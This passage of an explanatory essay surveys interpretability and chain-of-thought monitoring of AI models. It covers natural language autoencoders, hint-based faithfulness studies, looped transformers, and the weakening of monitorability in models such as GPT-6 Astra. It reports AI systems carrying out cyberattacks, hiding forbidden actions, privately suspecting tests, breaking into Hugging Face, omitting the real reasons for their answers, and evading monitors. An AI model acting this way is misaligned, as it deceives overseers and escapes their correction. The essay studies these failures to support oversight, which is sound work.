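A second Goodfire post reports that a model's prediction error rises by only 2.9 percent when it runs without the weakest 92 percent of its neurons' responses. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) found the work well thought through but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' models, because the architectures are secret.

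Even if it does, three percent of the neurons would remain unexplained. A model of this kind has over a million neurons, so that would be tens of thousands, and a dangerous behaviour might depend on them. The explained neurons could also interact in ways that are hard to foresee, as MYCIN's readable rules did.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team was now concentrating on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult. Meanwhile, Anthropic needed to know why its models had sometimes misbehaved, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real systems and trying to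 cover up forbidden actions. The team also expected developers to learn less from what models write, because more of the models' reasoning was happening without words.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues describe giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems where they could measure progress.

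One of the newer tools translates a network's internal numbers into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model being studied. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a short description, and the second must reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the information in the numbers. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning this in its output.

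The translator is an opaque network, and nothing in the training directly rewards truthful or clear wording. Training could in principle produce wording that misleads a human reader but still lets the second copy rebuild the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Rudin's objection to using a second model to explain an opaque one also applies here. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

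This approach gives up analysis in favor of better observation. But it has a practical advantage over weight-sparse transformers and concept-based models because developers can use it on the models they already sell.

### What written reasoning reveals

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing the next one. It can do longer calculations by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. To multiply 17 by 24, for instance, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them to get 408. Researchers call this a chain of thought. Developers encouraged models to write it because it improved their answers, so in this case readability came with a gain in performance.

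Written reasoning also helps with oversight, because a company can have a second AI model check it for signs that the first is about to do something forbidden. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running.

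But a chain of thought can leave out what determined the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain option. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, its chain of thought gave an argument for the answer but left out the reason the model had chosen it. Omissions are less likely when a task is so hard that the model can't do it without writing out its reasoning, because the text then has to contain the steps.

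*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), written by about forty researchers from rival companies, the British government and elsewhere, warned that even this limited readability might not last. Models learn ordinary language from human text, but reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, could gradually move their reasoning away from it. If developers also reward reasoning that looks good, models may learn to produce acceptable text that no longer reflects how they decide. This could happen even if the reward depends only on the final answer, since the same weights generate the reasoning and the answer. A company that repeatedly uses a monitor to find and fix faults in its training might also end up favouring models whose faults the monitor misses.

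### Reasoning without words

Some designs do more of the reasoning in numbers that nobody can read. Their appeal is efficiency. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its choice of one token conveys at most about 17 bits of information. The internal state from which it makes that choice might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Much of that is probably redundant, but a model that writes out its reasoning still discards almost all of its internal state whenever it chooses a word. (It keeps some numbers from earlier tokens for its attention steps, but these can't go back through the layers they have already passed.)

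One alternative feeds the whole state back into the network in place of a word. Another, the looped transformer, sends the state through the same layers several times before choosing a token, so the model can work for longer without writing anything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two looped models at different numbers of loops. Between four and eight loops, changes in how well a monitor could judge the models were not significantly linked to changes in their success rate or in how much they wrote. A company therefore could not rely on the length of the reasoning to tell whether a looped model had become harder to monitor.

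Davies and Bearman write that no leading model is confirmed to reason entirely without text. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Press reports suggested that it uses loops, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. In the model's safety report, quoted by The Stack, OpenAI described "a substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors could use its reasoning.

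In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best model tested before it had managed only six-minute problems, or thereabouts, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent study of a wider range of tasks, put the model's limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although Astra performed too well for the test to measure it precisely. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about thirty by the end of the decade.

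AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some weakened faster than the institute had expected. In AISI's simulated tests, recent models avoided detection better than earlier ones. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

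In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what their reasoning contains. Some architectural changes improved the first ability, as did lower perplexity (better text prediction). Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for how readable a model's reasoning is in practice, but the researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

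The perplexity result is the most troubling for anyone hoping to keep reasoning readable. A company can choose not to use loops, but predicting text better is the main purpose of a language model's initial training. Models wrote out their reasoning partly because they could do so little without it, and each general improvement makes doing so less necessary.

Training can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards a model when its reasoning R is informative about its answer A. They measure this as

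I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the answer before someone reads the reasoning, and H(A | R) the uncertainty afterwards. If a yes-or-no answer is a coin toss beforehand, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the answer with 90 percent confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to please one.

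The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning they had made harder to monitor in different ways, and the reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. In models they had not tampered with, monitors became better at predicting unsafe answers. These results are encouraging, but rewarding text that predicts the answer doesn't guarantee that the text gives the model's real reasons. A more capable model could still work out the answer without writing out its reasoning, then write an informative summary.

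### What developers have promised

The 2025 paper asked developers to create standard tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper. In September 2026, he wrote of wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose staff had also contributed to the paper, called Astra's apparent ability to solve hard competition problems without writing out its reasoning "extremely concerning".

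These promises are mostly to measure and report. An OpenAI researcher said the company would keep tracking the decline and investigating its causes, The Stack reported. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send regulators a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The report covers their evaluations and includes five random examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. TNW points out that inputs and outputs are what remains when a model stops reasoning in text.

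OpenAI reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that a company's concern for its reputation may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. They think most leading developers consider it important, but that each may hesitate to accept the alignment tax without knowing that its competitors will too, which makes preserving readable reasoning a coordination problem as well.

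Davies and Bearman propose five things for companies to report, such as how easily a person can follow the reasoning and how much it helps a monitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each reported some of these, and between them they have covered all five, but none has done so alone. Most of the published figures come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat. Davies and Bearman would let qualified outsiders see the unedited reasoning and relevant details of the architecture. Companies have reason to be reluctant, because a competitor that got hold of the reasoning could train its own models on it.
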